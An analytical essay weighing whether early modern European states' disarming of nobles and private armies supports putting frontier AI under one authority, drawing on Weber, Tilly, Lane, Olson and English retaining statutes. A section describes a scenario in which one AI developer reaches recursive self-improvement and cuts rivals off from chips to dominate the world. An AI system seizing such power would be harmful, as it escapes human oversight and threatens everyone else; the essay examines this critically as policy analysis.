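# State formation by disarming rival armed powers as a precedent for an AI monopoly

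## The monopoly on force and the argument drawn from it

State formation is the process by which governments came to rule fixed territories through their own officials, taxes and armies. In Europe, much of this process involved disarming rivals at home. Between about 1450 and 1860, rulers took the means of war away from nobles, military contractors, privateers and trading companies while building tax systems and bureaucracies. The resulting states included both absolute and constitutional monarchies. Political scientists call this control of armed force a monopoly on force. In 2026, some writers on artificial intelligence invoked that monopoly to argue that private companies cannot keep independent control of the most capable AI systems. Does the way European states disarmed their rivals support putting such systems under one authority?

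### Weber's definition

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as a human community that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a given territory. He defined it by its means rather than its ends because, he argued, political bodies had taken on almost every task at some time, and no task had always been exclusive to them. He added that force is neither the normal nor the only means a state uses, but it is the means specific to the state.

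The state claims a monopoly on the right to use force. Burglars and rioters use force in every country, but they do not disprove the monopoly as long as only the state can make force rightful. The word "successfully" in Weber's definition excludes claims that a state cannot enforce. A king who forbids private war but cannot stop a duke from waging it does not yet have the monopoly. Weber set no threshold for success, so historians have to judge each case, and they can reasonably disagree about the decade in which a kingdom gained the monopoly.

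Weber used "legitimate" to mean "considered to be legitimate" by the ruled, without implying approval. He listed three grounds for this belief (long custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and confidence in legal rules) and granted that fear and hope do a great deal to keep people obedient. A dictatorship can therefore hold a monopoly on force as fully as a republic can. The definition does not require accountability, meaning the power of others to inspect, refuse, punish or replace those who govern. Anyone who expects rights to follow from the monopoly therefore needs a separate reason.

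A state's monopoly on force, in Weber's sense, is a claim over its own territory only. Other states make the same claim over theirs, and no authority stands above them all. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, relies on this in *Anthropic and Alignment* when he calls international law "fake" because nobody has the means to enforce it. A government with complete control of its territory would therefore still face armed foreigners.

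Under a state monopoly on force, other people may use force only to the extent that the state permits it. The monopoly is therefore compatible with licensed private guards and with privateers, the owners of private warships commissioned by a government to attack enemy shipping. A government can control who may use force while many of the weapons are in private hands. Weber's account of how the modern state arose goes further. The prince began by expropriating the "private" holders of power beside him, who owned the means of war, administration and finance in their own right. By the end of that process, no official owned the money he paid out or the war machines he controlled. Disarming here covers both cases. It means removing a domestic rival's independent means of war by destroying, buying or absorbing them, or by leaving them in place under licence.

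Few European rulers of 1450 came close to Weber's standard. When a king went to war he summoned his vassals, and the French king could also summon their vassals through a general call to arms, the arrière-ban, though men could pay money instead of serving. Those who came brought their own equipment and followers. According to *Caste, Skill, and Training* (2014), by the middle of the century the French man-at-arms was the centre of a small team called a lance, with a squire, a page, a servant and two or three mounted archers. In Burgundy a lance might number as many as nine. English lords kept retinues, armed followers bound to them by fee, badge or household service. Italian states had no standing armies and, according to Fletcher's *Warfare*, signed contracts with mercenary captains, who recruited the men-at-arms themselves. The strongest towns of central Europe had freed themselves from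 their lords and ruled countryside of their own. France was starting to change. In 1439 the Estates-General, the assembly of the kingdom, granted the king the exclusive right to raise troops and a tax, the taille, to pay for them. Part of the nobility revolted the next year, but by 1445 the king had fifteen standing companies with 9,000 men, about 6,000 of them combatants. A chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of Private Security Studies* traces the movement from the private wars of knights, through mercenaries, to the first standing armies, and expressly denies that it was linear or inevitable.

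### Frontier AI and three ways to monopolise it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and an AI developer is a company or public body that trains them. In November 2026 the leading developers had models of similar capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one public index of capability and trailed it by three points on another. Google had also just released new models.

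An AI developer depends on two assets, weights and compute. Weights are the very large set of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model performs well, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model. A thief can copy that file and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a cannon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Compute means specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and the work they do. Developers need it to train and run models. Chips are physical objects that somebody must manufacture, house and supply with electricity, so an authority can find and count them much more easily than copies of a file.

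An AI monopoly exists when one authority controls all frontier AI, in a country or worldwide. It could come about in at least three ways, and the differences between them affect which lessons from European history apply.

A state could take over its developers. The journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he insisted that he meant expropriation, which is also Weber's word for what princes did to the private owners of arms and offices. Such a takeover would reach only developers in the state's own territory, and those abroad would carry on.

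Developers could also merge into a single body, or one developer could get so far ahead that it shuts out the rest. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described both possibilities and a milder one to his staff in October 2026, according to The Information, which cited people familiar with his remarks.

The milder possibility is an international body that would enforce safety standards and audit the most powerful systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI had already proposed such an agency in May 2023, and Altman favoured this outcome. Inc. Russia noted that the agency would need the cooperation of every country that builds frontier models, including China. Developers would keep their weights and compute and continue to compete under inspection, so this arrangement would not be an AI monopoly.

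Altman named the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who suggested about ten years ago that AI research might follow the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The main developers would merge, or work under one organisation that supplied its models to member countries. The label is now a little unfair to Hassabis, because in July 2026 he proposed a federally overseen standards body that would test models before release and leave the companies separate, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

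Sam Altman called the outcome in which one company shuts out all its rivals the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It starts from recursive self-improvement, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines as the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. The first developer to reach that point would gain overwhelming economic power and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", a phrase that The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* took from the original report. The melting need not be literal, since cutting rivals off from chips would be enough. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," Altman said, explaining that he had included it for completeness. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. The company plans to decide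 within a year which outcome to promote.

Takeover by a national government is the form that most resembles kings disarming dukes, but it was not among the three. The shut-out also has a medieval parallel. According to the *Routledge Handbook of Private Security Studies*, kings in the late eleventh century were private contestants for public authority, on an equal footing with their competitors. One armed contender beat the others and only later became what people now recognise as the state. A developer that defeated its rivals would be more like that king than like a modern government that nationalises an industry under existing law.

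### The argument from precedent

The appeal to the monopoly on force became prominent in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on military use of the company's models. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, argued that a state which a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. American law lets a citizen own a gun but not a working tank or a nuclear bomb. If frontier AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, he reasoned, the heads of AI companies will be warlords and elected governments will be subordinate to them. He predicted that no state will accept this, so every state will try to seize control of frontier AI "in some way" once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, and he advised the companies to submit.

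Neither Smith nor Thompson sets out the historical case in full. Put together from its parts, the argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Order is fragile where several powers hold decisive arms.
2. European rulers secured order by disarming their rivals at home.
3. The monopoly on force that resulted brought regular taxation, administration and, in time, rights.
4. Frontier AI is becoming a decisive means of force, and it is in several hands.
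5. The conditions that made disarming work, and that let rights follow, hold for AI as well.

Conclusion: one authority should take control of frontier AI now, and others should make that authority answerable afterwards.

Premise 1 generalises Smith's claim that a state cannot do its basic work if a private militia can defeat it. Smith and Thompson both argue for premise 4. Premises 2 and 3 come from historical sociology, especially the work of Charles Tilly, who compared the makers of states to racketeers. *The Algorithm is the Musket* (E-International Relations, 2025) applies his scheme to American AI firms. Only premise 5 connects the history to the present, but hardly anyone who invokes the monopoly on force in the AI debate defends it.

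Premise 4 is partly a forecast. Thompson concedes that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military", and his case depends on where the technology is heading. It is easier to establish that AI is in "several hands". Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, and the comparison of models in November fits that. She also describes how AI could become decisive without any developer raising an army. If only other AI can counter AI-run forces, every country's military ends up wholly dependent on AI for defence.

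Thompson comes near to accepting premises 1 and 4 while rejecting the conclusion. He thinks it intolerable for the United States to let an independent power structure develop around AI, and he would rather see the government hold unimaginable power than a company's chief executive. But he also argues that the best defence against AI will be AI, that more of it is safer than less, and that developers should be free to publish their weights. Weber's definition allows AI companies to be subordinate to the state while AI itself is widespread, since a state can license what it does not own. A government that required every developer to hold a licence, and could withdraw it, would have a monopoly on permission to develop frontier AI without having a monopoly on the AI itself. Someone who argues for putting all the weights and compute under one authority therefore has to explain why licensing or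 inspection would not be enough.

The order of events in the conclusion is also open to dispute. Altman rejected it in July 2026, if Infobae reports him correctly. He said it would be terrible for one company, person or model to hold more power than the rest of the world combined, and that the long-term result would be disaster even if it brought some short-term safety. He was not speaking of governments, but his objection does not obviously weaken when the single holder is a ministry or the merged laboratory in his own "Demis plan".

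### What an argument from history has to show

Someone who argues by historical analogy reasons that a past case had certain features and a certain outcome followed, so a present case with the same features is likely to have a similar outcome. They need to show much more than resemblance, because any two large events resemble each other in some way.

First, the features must have caused the outcome, not merely preceded it. Suppose that rights appeared in Europe some generations after rulers had disarmed the nobility. The monopoly may have produced them. Equally, rights may have survived where an assembly or a court kept some hold on the ruler's money throughout. The sequence would then be the same, but the lesson would be nearly the opposite, that the holder should be constrained before being given the arms. Only a comparison between states can distinguish these explanations, and Europe offers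 one, since some rulers who built standing armies became absolute and others did not. An advocate therefore cannot cite the constitutional successes alone. Weber himself thought that the expropriation of private powers had gone on everywhere "with varying success".

For the precedent to apply to AI, the features the two cases share must also be the ones that produced the historical outcome. Early modern rulers paid for their armies by taking money, goods and men from their subjects, and they relied on human soldiers, who could desert or refuse orders. If rights grew out of that dependence, then whether the holder of an AI monopoly would depend on a population in the same way matters much more than the number of competing developers. Weber was cautious about a similar analogy. He compared the prince's expropriation of private warlords with the capitalist's expropriation of independent producers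 and called the parallel complete, but he declined to infer that revolutionaries who had captured the state could go on to expropriate businesses, because he thought companies follow "quite different laws" from political administration.

The choice of precedent can also shape the conclusion. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution, especially in information and communications, eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety and security. He rejects them for AI. Readers who class AI with communications technologies will find Thierer's history more relevant, while those who class it with private armies will find Weber's more relevant. The classification therefore needs its own argument, which belongs under premise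 4.

Rulers took some four centuries to disarm their rivals, and the "in time" of premise 3 includes long stretches in which subjects had little protection from the ruler who had won. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. If that forecast is right, the holder of an AI monopoly could become far stronger within months, before courts or legislatures had settled how to control it. Slower progress would weaken the case for consolidating now.

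The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, and the premises are not independent, because evidence about why rights followed disarming in Europe bears on both premise 3 and premise 5. A failed premise would not show that an AI monopoly is a bad idea. Someone might favour one for reasons unrelated to Europe, such as the fear that competing developers will cut corners on safety, but would then have to defend it without the precedent.

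## Protection, extraction and the state as a racket

According to premise 1, order is fragile where several powers hold decisive arms. The best-developed reasons for believing this come from social scientists who treat government as a business that deals in force. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, went furthest and compared European rulers with gangsters. He saw them as "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" who fought to overcome their competitors and enjoy power over a territory. He rejected the views that states grew out of a social contract or out of an open market in which rulers offered protection to willing buyers. Tilly admitted that he offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so historians can use his argument to decide what to look for, but not to settle what happened.

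### Four uses of force

Tilly divided the organised violence of states into four activities, each of which left a different kind of organisation behind.

| Activity | What the ruler's agents do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminate or neutralise rivals outside the ruler's territory | Armies, navies and their supporting services |
| State making | Eliminate or neutralise rivals inside it | Lasting means of surveillance and control |
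| Protection | Eliminate or neutralise the enemies of the ruler's clients | Courts and assemblies through which clients demand the protection due to them |
| Extraction | Acquire the means for the other three | Tax offices, treasuries and accounts |

State making, in this narrow sense, means disarming domestic rivals. A ruler's clients were the people whose support the ruler needed most. In the earlier centuries, these were usually landlords, armed retainers and churchmen.

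In Tilly's idealised sequence, a great lord wins enough wars to dominate a large territory. To keep fighting, he takes men, arms, food, lodging, transport and money from the people who live there. Other lords live off the same people and have their own soldiers, so he has to destroy them, weaken them or buy them off. He also needs collectors, courts and clerks to bring in the taxes, and their presence makes it harder for new rivals to establish themselves. With more revenue and fewer enemies at home, he can field a larger army. He also gains allies who lend him money, supply technical skills or keep the rest of the population obedient, and in return they expect protection against their own rivals.

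A state can form in this sequence without anyone wanting one. The lord wants to win his next war and hires a tax collector because he is short of money. Tilly argued that rulers neither intended to create national states nor usually foresaw them. He wrote that the suppression of rivals looks in retrospect like an "awesome, noble, prescient enterprise", but that it followed almost inevitably from the pursuit of power. Premise 2 therefore needs careful reading, because although order followed when rulers disarmed their rivals, it was not necessarily their aim.

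Tilly proposed that the more expensive a state's activity was, the larger the organisation it left behind. Brandenburg-Prussia tried to match the armies of larger neighbours from a small population and ended up with an immense military bureaucracy. Portugal acquired a massive apparatus trying to close the Mediterranean to its merchants' competitors in the spice trade, though the attempt failed. Holland collected high taxes with a small apparatus because it was rich and commercial, and trade is generally cheaper to tax than land. A government's size is therefore a poor guide to how well it protected people.

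Even after defeating local rivals, no monarch could govern more than a small city-state with soldiers alone, and none could afford enough officials to reach every subject. Until the French Revolution, every European government relied on local magnates, such as Prussian junkers and English justices of the peace, who might side with rebels. Rulers bought the loyalty of many magnates with tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, so the magnates' income came to depend on the regime's survival. Governments later placed their own officials in the villages and created police forces separate from the army.

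### Who produces the danger?

"Protection" can mean a friend's shelter or a gangster's demand for money. Tilly distinguishes racketeers, who create a threat and then charge for reducing it, from legitimate protectors, who supply a needed shield and have little control over whether the danger appears. A protector is more clearly legitimate if he charges no more than his competitors. By this standard, a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own activities.

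A king who seizes a border town, provokes an invasion and then taxes his subjects for their defence is a racketeer to the extent that he caused the invasion. The invading army is still real, and even a farmer who would rather not pay may need protection from it. The king's share of the blame depends on what the neighbour would have done otherwise. If the neighbour was going to attack within a year or two anyway, the king hastened the danger but did not create it. A historian who applies the test therefore has to estimate how much danger the same subjects would have faced under a peaceful king, which is very hard to know for most wars. When two kings arm against each other, each can truthfully say that his subjects need protection from the other's army, so an observer who judges one king at a time might clear both of racketeering, even though together they created the whole danger.

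The price of protection is no easier to judge. Once a king has disarmed every rival in his realm, his subjects can compare what he charges only with what rulers abroad charge.

A lord on a raided border is also a hard case, because he may have provoked some of the raids himself. The Percy and Dacre families, for example, kept armies and castles along England's frontier with Scotland. Such a lord was a legitimate protector, even with a private army, if he charged moderate dues and kept out raiders who would have come whatever he did. But if he led raids of his own and the Scots retaliated, he was producing part of the danger that his tenants paid him to stop. Tilly notes that the Percys and Dacres threatened the Crown but also shielded it from Scottish invasion, so a king who disarmed them had to find another way to guard the border.

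The lord may therefore pass the test while the king fails it, even if the law is entirely on the king's side. Tilly's question is separate from Weber's, which was whose force people consider rightful. On legitimacy, Tilly preferred the view of the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who defined it as the probability that other authorities will confirm a given authority's decisions. Under this definition, the opinion of the ruled does not matter much. Tilly added that other power holders are much more likely to back an authority with substantial force, partly from fear of retaliation and partly because they want a stable environment.

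### Lane's prince and his merchant

The economic historian Frederic Lane had already worked out the price of protection as if governments were firms. In the example that Tilly reports, a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds. He collects 75 million in taxes for the purpose and keeps the difference:

75 − 50 = 25 million pounds of tribute.

One of his subjects is a merchant whose share of the taxes is 10 pounds. For that he gets secure access to world markets, while his foreign competitors each pay their own princes 15 pounds. The merchant gains what Lane called a protection rent:

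15 − 10 = 5 pounds.

The prince and the merchant both profit from the same taxes. A merchant may sensibly support a ruler who overcharges him for protection, as long as foreign rulers charge their own merchants even more.

Lane also argued that force becomes more expensive when suppliers compete. Competition between bakers keeps the price of bread down, but rival warlords in a valley each need enough soldiers to beat the other, and the villagers pay for both armies. If one warlord wins, one army is enough. Lane also thought that producing violence had large economies of scale, so that each additional village costs less to protect than the one before. Force would then be a natural monopoly, a business that one supplier can run more cheaply than several.

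The area that one supplier of protection could cover most cheaply changed over time. Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, wrote that in much of medieval Europe a ruler who governed more than one province faced disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly keep a single province unless its forces were strong enough to conquer a national kingdom. Competition made protection more expensive while new monopolies were replacing old ones. In the age of atomic weapons, Lane wrote, there was perhaps "no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world". Nearly seventy years later, several states have atomic weapons and none has absorbed the others. Economies of scale may favour a monopoly, but rivals who can destroy one another can prevent it for a long time.

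How the monopolist behaves depends on who owns the government. Citizens in general would want taxes to fall from 75 towards the cost of 50, and would want their merchants to have the largest possible advantage abroad. A self-interested monarch would try to increase his surplus of 25 and would not care about the merchants' advantage of 5. Managers who owned the government would pay themselves high wages, which might raise the cost from 50 to 65, and would still charge as much above it as they could. Tilly added a case that Lane had omitted, in which a dominant class owns the government, collects the surplus and adjusts protection to suit its own businesses.

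Tilly thought Lane's ideas were too confined by the economics of ordinary firms. His most obvious complaint was that Lane called taxpayers "customers" and defended the idea of a forced sale by saying they could always refuse and take the consequences. Lane's own defence was better than that. He pointed out that a patient with one hospital in reach, or a buyer in a famine, has little choice either, and that many taxpayers did have alternatives. Serfs ran away to towns, and because of smuggling a king could charge a higher salt tax in the centre of his kingdom than near its frontiers. These alternatives didn't help peasants who lived far from any town or border. Lane used the word "plunder" only for exactions so heavy that the payer could not keep paying and also maintain production.

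A more damaging objection is that Lane did not separate the cost of producing violence from the cost of protecting the people who pay for it. The prince's 50 covers both fighting foreign enemies and controlling disobedient subjects. Suppose 30 goes on the enemies and 20 on making the subjects obey. The subjects then pay 75 for defence that costs 30, and part of the other 45 pays for the soldiers who collect the money. The tribute of 25 therefore understates what the subjects pay beyond the cost of their protection, unless the 20 also protects them from one another. Tilly distinguished four activities in an attempt to separate these uses of the same army.

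### Cannon and the size of states

If force has economies of scale, we still need to explain why large states won when they did. Bean (1973) took up this question in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* because he thought any account of Europe's economic growth had to address it. In Tilly's summary of the thesis, larger armies were more effective but harder to command, and the best size for a state was the point where these effects balanced. Better cannon made small medieval forts vulnerable in the fifteenth century, and the balance then shifted towards larger armies, standing armies and centralised governments.

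Tilly thought that Bean had the dates wrong, because armies did not turn to infantry-backed artillery sieges of fortified cities until the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and by then engineers had designed fortifications that could withstand cannon. (Tilly calls these the *trace italienne*. Parker (2022) wants to discard that term as fallacious in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, though he still defends the idea of a military revolution.) Naval warfare was becoming more decisive at the same time, which could have favoured small maritime powers such as the Dutch Republic. Tilly also doubted there was a clear trend to explain, since the Habsburg Empire broke up while Poland and Russia stayed large but loosely organised. He was surprised that Lane and Bean, both economic historians, had paid so little attention to the capital that rulers needed for military expansion.

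The dating is less clear-cut than Tilly suggests. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, cites the Ottoman capture of Constantinople in 1453 as proof that early siege guns could destroy the most advanced fortifications of their day. But Spruyt also reports that some historians find important administrative innovations under Norman and French rulers by the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology, so cannon cannot have caused them.

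Only the part of Bean's thesis about money survives. Tilly granted that expensive fortifications favoured states with a larger tax base, and that after about 1500 the princes who could afford costly armies were able to conquer new territory. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2012) built a similar model, in which the effect of war on state building depends on how much war costs and how politically fragmented the country was beforehand. They use it to explain why European powers diverged as war became more expensive, with military competition pushing some rulers, but not all, towards a strong central state.

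### The bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson used the China of the 1920s, where warlords controlled much of the country, to explain why a ruler with no armed rivals left would do anything for his subjects. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed heavily but also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually and the bandits soon moved on.

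Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares the incentives of roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. People then have little reason to produce anything, and there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and can collect again next year, so he takes only part of each harvest as tax to keep his subjects planting. He forbids anyone to murder them because they are his source of income, and he will pay for roads or flood defences if they increase what he can tax.

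How far he will go depends on his share of the country's income. Call the share t. If he spends one more unit on public goods and total income rises by ΔY, he receives t × ΔY. He keeps spending until the last unit only just pays for itself:

t × ΔY = 1, so ΔY = 1/t.

A ruler who receives half of any increase in national income (t = 0.5) keeps spending on public goods until the last unit spent raises income by 2. He builds a road that costs 1 and raises income by 3, because his share is 1.5. He doesn't build a bridge that costs 1 and raises income by 1.6, because his share is only 0.8, although the country would have gained 0.6. A ruler who receives a third of any increase requires a return of 3. By the same rule, the ruler with a half share stops raising taxes when the last unit collected reduces national income by 2.

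Olson's rule applies to any group in power, and it implies that a group with a larger stake in the country stops taking sooner. In one of his examples, a majority earns three-fifths of national income in the market and takes another fifth in transfers, which gives it a stake of four-fifths. It therefore stops taking more when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25. A lobby with a stake of 1% has no reason to stop until the damage reaches a hundred times its gain.

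All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 4 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a king who expects to reign for forty years can collect 160 in tax. One who expects to last five years can collect only 20, so he does better to seize the mill. He also has reason to repudiate his debts and debase the coinage. As his expected reign shrinks towards nothing, his incentives become those of the roving bandit. A secure king can promise not to do such things, but his subjects know that no judge can overrule him and that his prospects may change, so they will invest less than they would under a government that somebody else could hold to its promises. Olson thought this gave subjects a selfish reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and to welcome an heir.

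### How far this supports premise 1

Lane and Olson supply a mechanism for premise 1. Armed rivals force each other to spend more, and war makes them plan for the shorter term. Olson observes in a note that a ruler who is unsure which territory he will hold next year starts to treat his current one as a roving bandit would, even if he expects to rule somewhere. Tilly writes that before the seventeenth century a child on the throne reliably meant civil war, because great lords had their own troops. But those lords had troops under adult kings too, so while their armies made civil war possible, it often took a dispute over who should govern to start one.

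Olson's comparison is also narrower than the premise, because he compares one secure ruler with uncoordinated theft. Several lords who are each secure in their own county are all stationary bandits, and he does not show that people would be better off if one of them conquered the rest. His case against voluntary order does not apply neatly to a few powers either. Among a million people, each person receives about a millionth of the benefit of peace but bears the full burden of working for it, so few will try. Olson expects small groups to agree, and he cites hunting bands of 50 or 100 people who keep the peace by consensus. Four or five armed lords are also a small group, although they have more to gain from conquering one another than hunters do.

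Olson also traces democracy to a balance of force. When no leader can overpower the others, and their followers are too intermingled for each leader to carve out a territory, the leaders' best option is to share power. He places England after 1689 and the thirteen American colonies in this category. Premise 1 is therefore too broad. It is most plausible where one contender has a real chance of defeating the rest, or where each can retreat into his own domain. Applying it to AI developers requires showing that they are in one of those positions, not just how many of them there are.

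Tilly also argued that once a lord had secured his own territory, he fought his neighbours for the same reasons and on a larger scale. Disarming rivals at home gave him more men and money for these wars.

These theories concentrate on force and money. In *Profits from Power*, his collected essays, Lane limited himself to one of "the many sources of power", physical violence and the threat of it. The theories' most serious omission is belief. Spruyt asks why, if subjects cared only about efficient protection, more warlords did not become kings while kings were still weak. Instead, dynasties lasted a long time. Spruyt treats Tilly's theory as a kind of contract between ruler and subject. That is an odd reading, because Tilly rejects the social contract at the outset, but the puzzle remains. Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy may help explain it, since lords who had inherited their lands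 had an interest in upholding a king who had inherited his crown.

Law also limited rulers before any of them had a monopoly. A vassal normally owed armed service for about forty days a year, and a king who wanted soldiers for longer had to pay or persuade them. In Olson's theory, by contrast, courts that can restrain the ruler appear only once no one can establish an autocracy. Religion limited rulers too. Medieval thinkers ranked those who prayed above those who fought and imagined Christian Europe as one community under pope and emperor. Spruyt argues that the stalemate between popes and emperors created an opening for territorial states to emerge, which no calculation of military costs would have predicted.

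Tilly gives consent some role. He argues that people who resisted taxes and conscription forced rulers to grant them rights, though he treats these rights as concessions that rulers made in order to wage war. Spruyt goes further and argues that a ruler can monopolise violence only if people regard the government as at least partly legitimate. If Spruyt is right, rulers needed some acceptance before they could finish disarming their rivals.

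## Disarming the nobility in Tudor England and Bourbon France

According to premise 2, European rulers secured order by disarming their rivals at home. In England and France, the most dangerous of these rivals were nobles with their own soldiers. A king could not simply do away with these nobles because, as Tilly points out, he needed some of them to bring their men to his wars, even though they might join his enemies.

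Hugh Peshall, a gentleman of the English Midlands, was useful and dangerous in this way. *Ties of Service and Military Identity in Sixteenth Century England* (Norton, 2022) describes how he came before the justices at Ludlow in 1477 for giving liveries, the clothing or badges of a follower, to fourteen men. In the same year he led seventy-two others in an attack on Sir William Young's house, where they beat the servants severely. In August 1485 he took his followers to Bosworth, where Lord Stanley sent him to strengthen the front line of Henry Tudor's army. Armed followings of this kind helped Henry win the battle and become Henry VII, and his courts then spent twenty years prosecuting them.

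### Four methods

A king could deal with a lord's independent means of war in four ways. He could destroy them, by demolishing a castle or punishing the owner until he gave up his followers. He could persuade the lord to stop using them, usually by granting him offices, pardons or privileges in return. He could license them, letting the lord keep his men on conditions the king set. Or he could absorb them, by moving the men and their commanders into forces that answered to the Crown.

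| Method | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Ruinous fines for illegal retaining; defeat of the northern earls (1569) | Razing of interior fortresses (1626); the duelling edict and an execution under it (1626–1627); siege of La Rochelle (1627–1628) |
| Buy | Pardons and restored places on the royal council | Toleration for Protestants at Alès (1629); shares in provincial taxes |
| License | Retaining statutes of 1468 and 1504; licences to retain; wardens of the Scottish border | Protestant garrisons before 1629 |
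| Absorb | The Crown's own body of retainers; county militia under lords lieutenant | The army of Le Tellier and Louvois |

Demolishing a castle prevented anyone from using it against the king, but also deprived him of a defence against invaders. Licensing a lord to keep armed men cost little and kept them available for the next war, but also for the next rebellion. Taking the men into royal service gave the king their use without that risk, provided he could afford to pay them.

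### Retinues and the laws on retaining

An English lord assembled a retinue by offering fees, livery and protection. The more important followers sealed a contract called an indenture. In December 1474, for example, James Blount promised to ride with Lord Hastings whenever required, with as many men as he could raise, at Hastings's expense. According to Norton, Blount swore to side with Hastings against anyone, with an exception for his own nephew, Lord Mountjoy, once the boy came of age. Such loyalties did not always outlast the lord. After Richard III had Hastings executed in 1483, Peshall and other retainers looked for new patrons.

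Retainers also ran estates, gave legal advice and added to a lord's dignity by riding behind him. Parliament objected to "maintenance", which meant backing a follower's quarrels, including lawsuits, whether or not the follower was in the right. A jury might hesitate to convict a man who wore a duke's badge. McKelvie (2012), in *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism*, stresses that Parliament regulated retaining through a series of acts but never outlawed it. The first full statute, in 1390, restricted who could give livery and to whom. The House of Commons pressed for most of the early laws, so the campaign against retinues did not begin as a royal plan to monopolise force.

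Edward IV's statute of 1468 extended the law from livery and badges to any retaining by "writing, oath, or promise", and allowed a lord to retain only household servants, estate officers and lawyers. It declared existing indentures outside these categories void. But it also exempted payments for "lawful service" without defining the phrase, and the editor of the text that the Ames Foundation reprints asks in a footnote whether this exemption cancels the whole act. Hastings certainly found a way to retain men under the act, since his indentures with Blount and Peshall both date from the decade after it.

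Under the 1468 act, a lord owed 100 shillings (£5) for each livery or badge he illegally gave. He also owed 100 shillings a month for each man he retained by oath, indenture or promise, and the man himself owed the same. McKelvie credits a statute of 1504 with making the fine depend on how long the offence lasted, but that statute seems to have extended the existing monthly charge to livery. A man needed an income of only 40 shillings a year to vote in county elections, so for a follower at that level, one month's fine was two and a half years' income.

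Henry VII's main difficulty was getting anyone convicted. The Star Chamber Act of 1487, reprinted in *Henry VII*, listed liveries and retaining by indenture among the abuses it was meant to punish. The 1504 act let an informer take a complaint to the chancellor in Star Chamber, to the King's Bench, or to the council attending the king, as long as three councillors sat and two of them were lords. These judges could also summon a suspect without a complaint, question him on oath and convict him on his answers. This made a local jury unnecessary, which McKelvie thinks was probably the purpose, since a great peer could intimidate a county court with the same retinue he was on trial for keeping. The act also threatened jurors with fines of £10 if they failed to convict.

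McKelvie found 334 cases of illegal livery or retaining between 1390 and about 1520, 148 of them from Henry VII's reign. Prosecutors brought roughly six cases a year between 1488 and 1503, and eight or nine a year after the 1504 act. That was far more than under any earlier king, but still very few for a whole kingdom. Most defendants bought a pardon or ignored the charge. In 1491 Henry ordered his chief justice to drop proceedings against eleven Surrey men, including three brewers and an innholder, because he had already received their fines for wearing the Earl of Arundel's livery.

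Kings also enforced the law when it suited them. McKelvie found no livery cases between 1471 and 1476, when Edward IV was preparing to invade France and needed the gentry to recruit soldiers. He suggests that the king quietly relaxed the law, though he concedes that this relies heavily on an absence of evidence, and there were long gaps at other times too.

Henry VII's reputation for severity owes something to a story that Francis Bacon told more than a century later. The king, a guest of the Earl of Oxford, notices men in livery who are not household servants, thanks his host, and then takes legal action against him. McKelvie found no charge against Oxford, but he did find that in 1505 the authorities indicted three men for wearing Oxford's livery after the earl had dismissed them. Bacon's story may be a garbled version of that case.

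### The fine on Lord Bergavenny

The largest surviving case against a lay peer had a firmer basis. In 1507 indictments in Kent accused George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, of illegally retaining 471 men, and the court set his fine at about £70,650. The statutory rate explains the figure:

471 men × £5 = £2,355 a month, and £70,650 ÷ £2,355 = 30 months.

The total corresponds to exactly thirty months, which would fit an offence lasting from the summer of 1504, when that year's act took effect, to the end of 1506.

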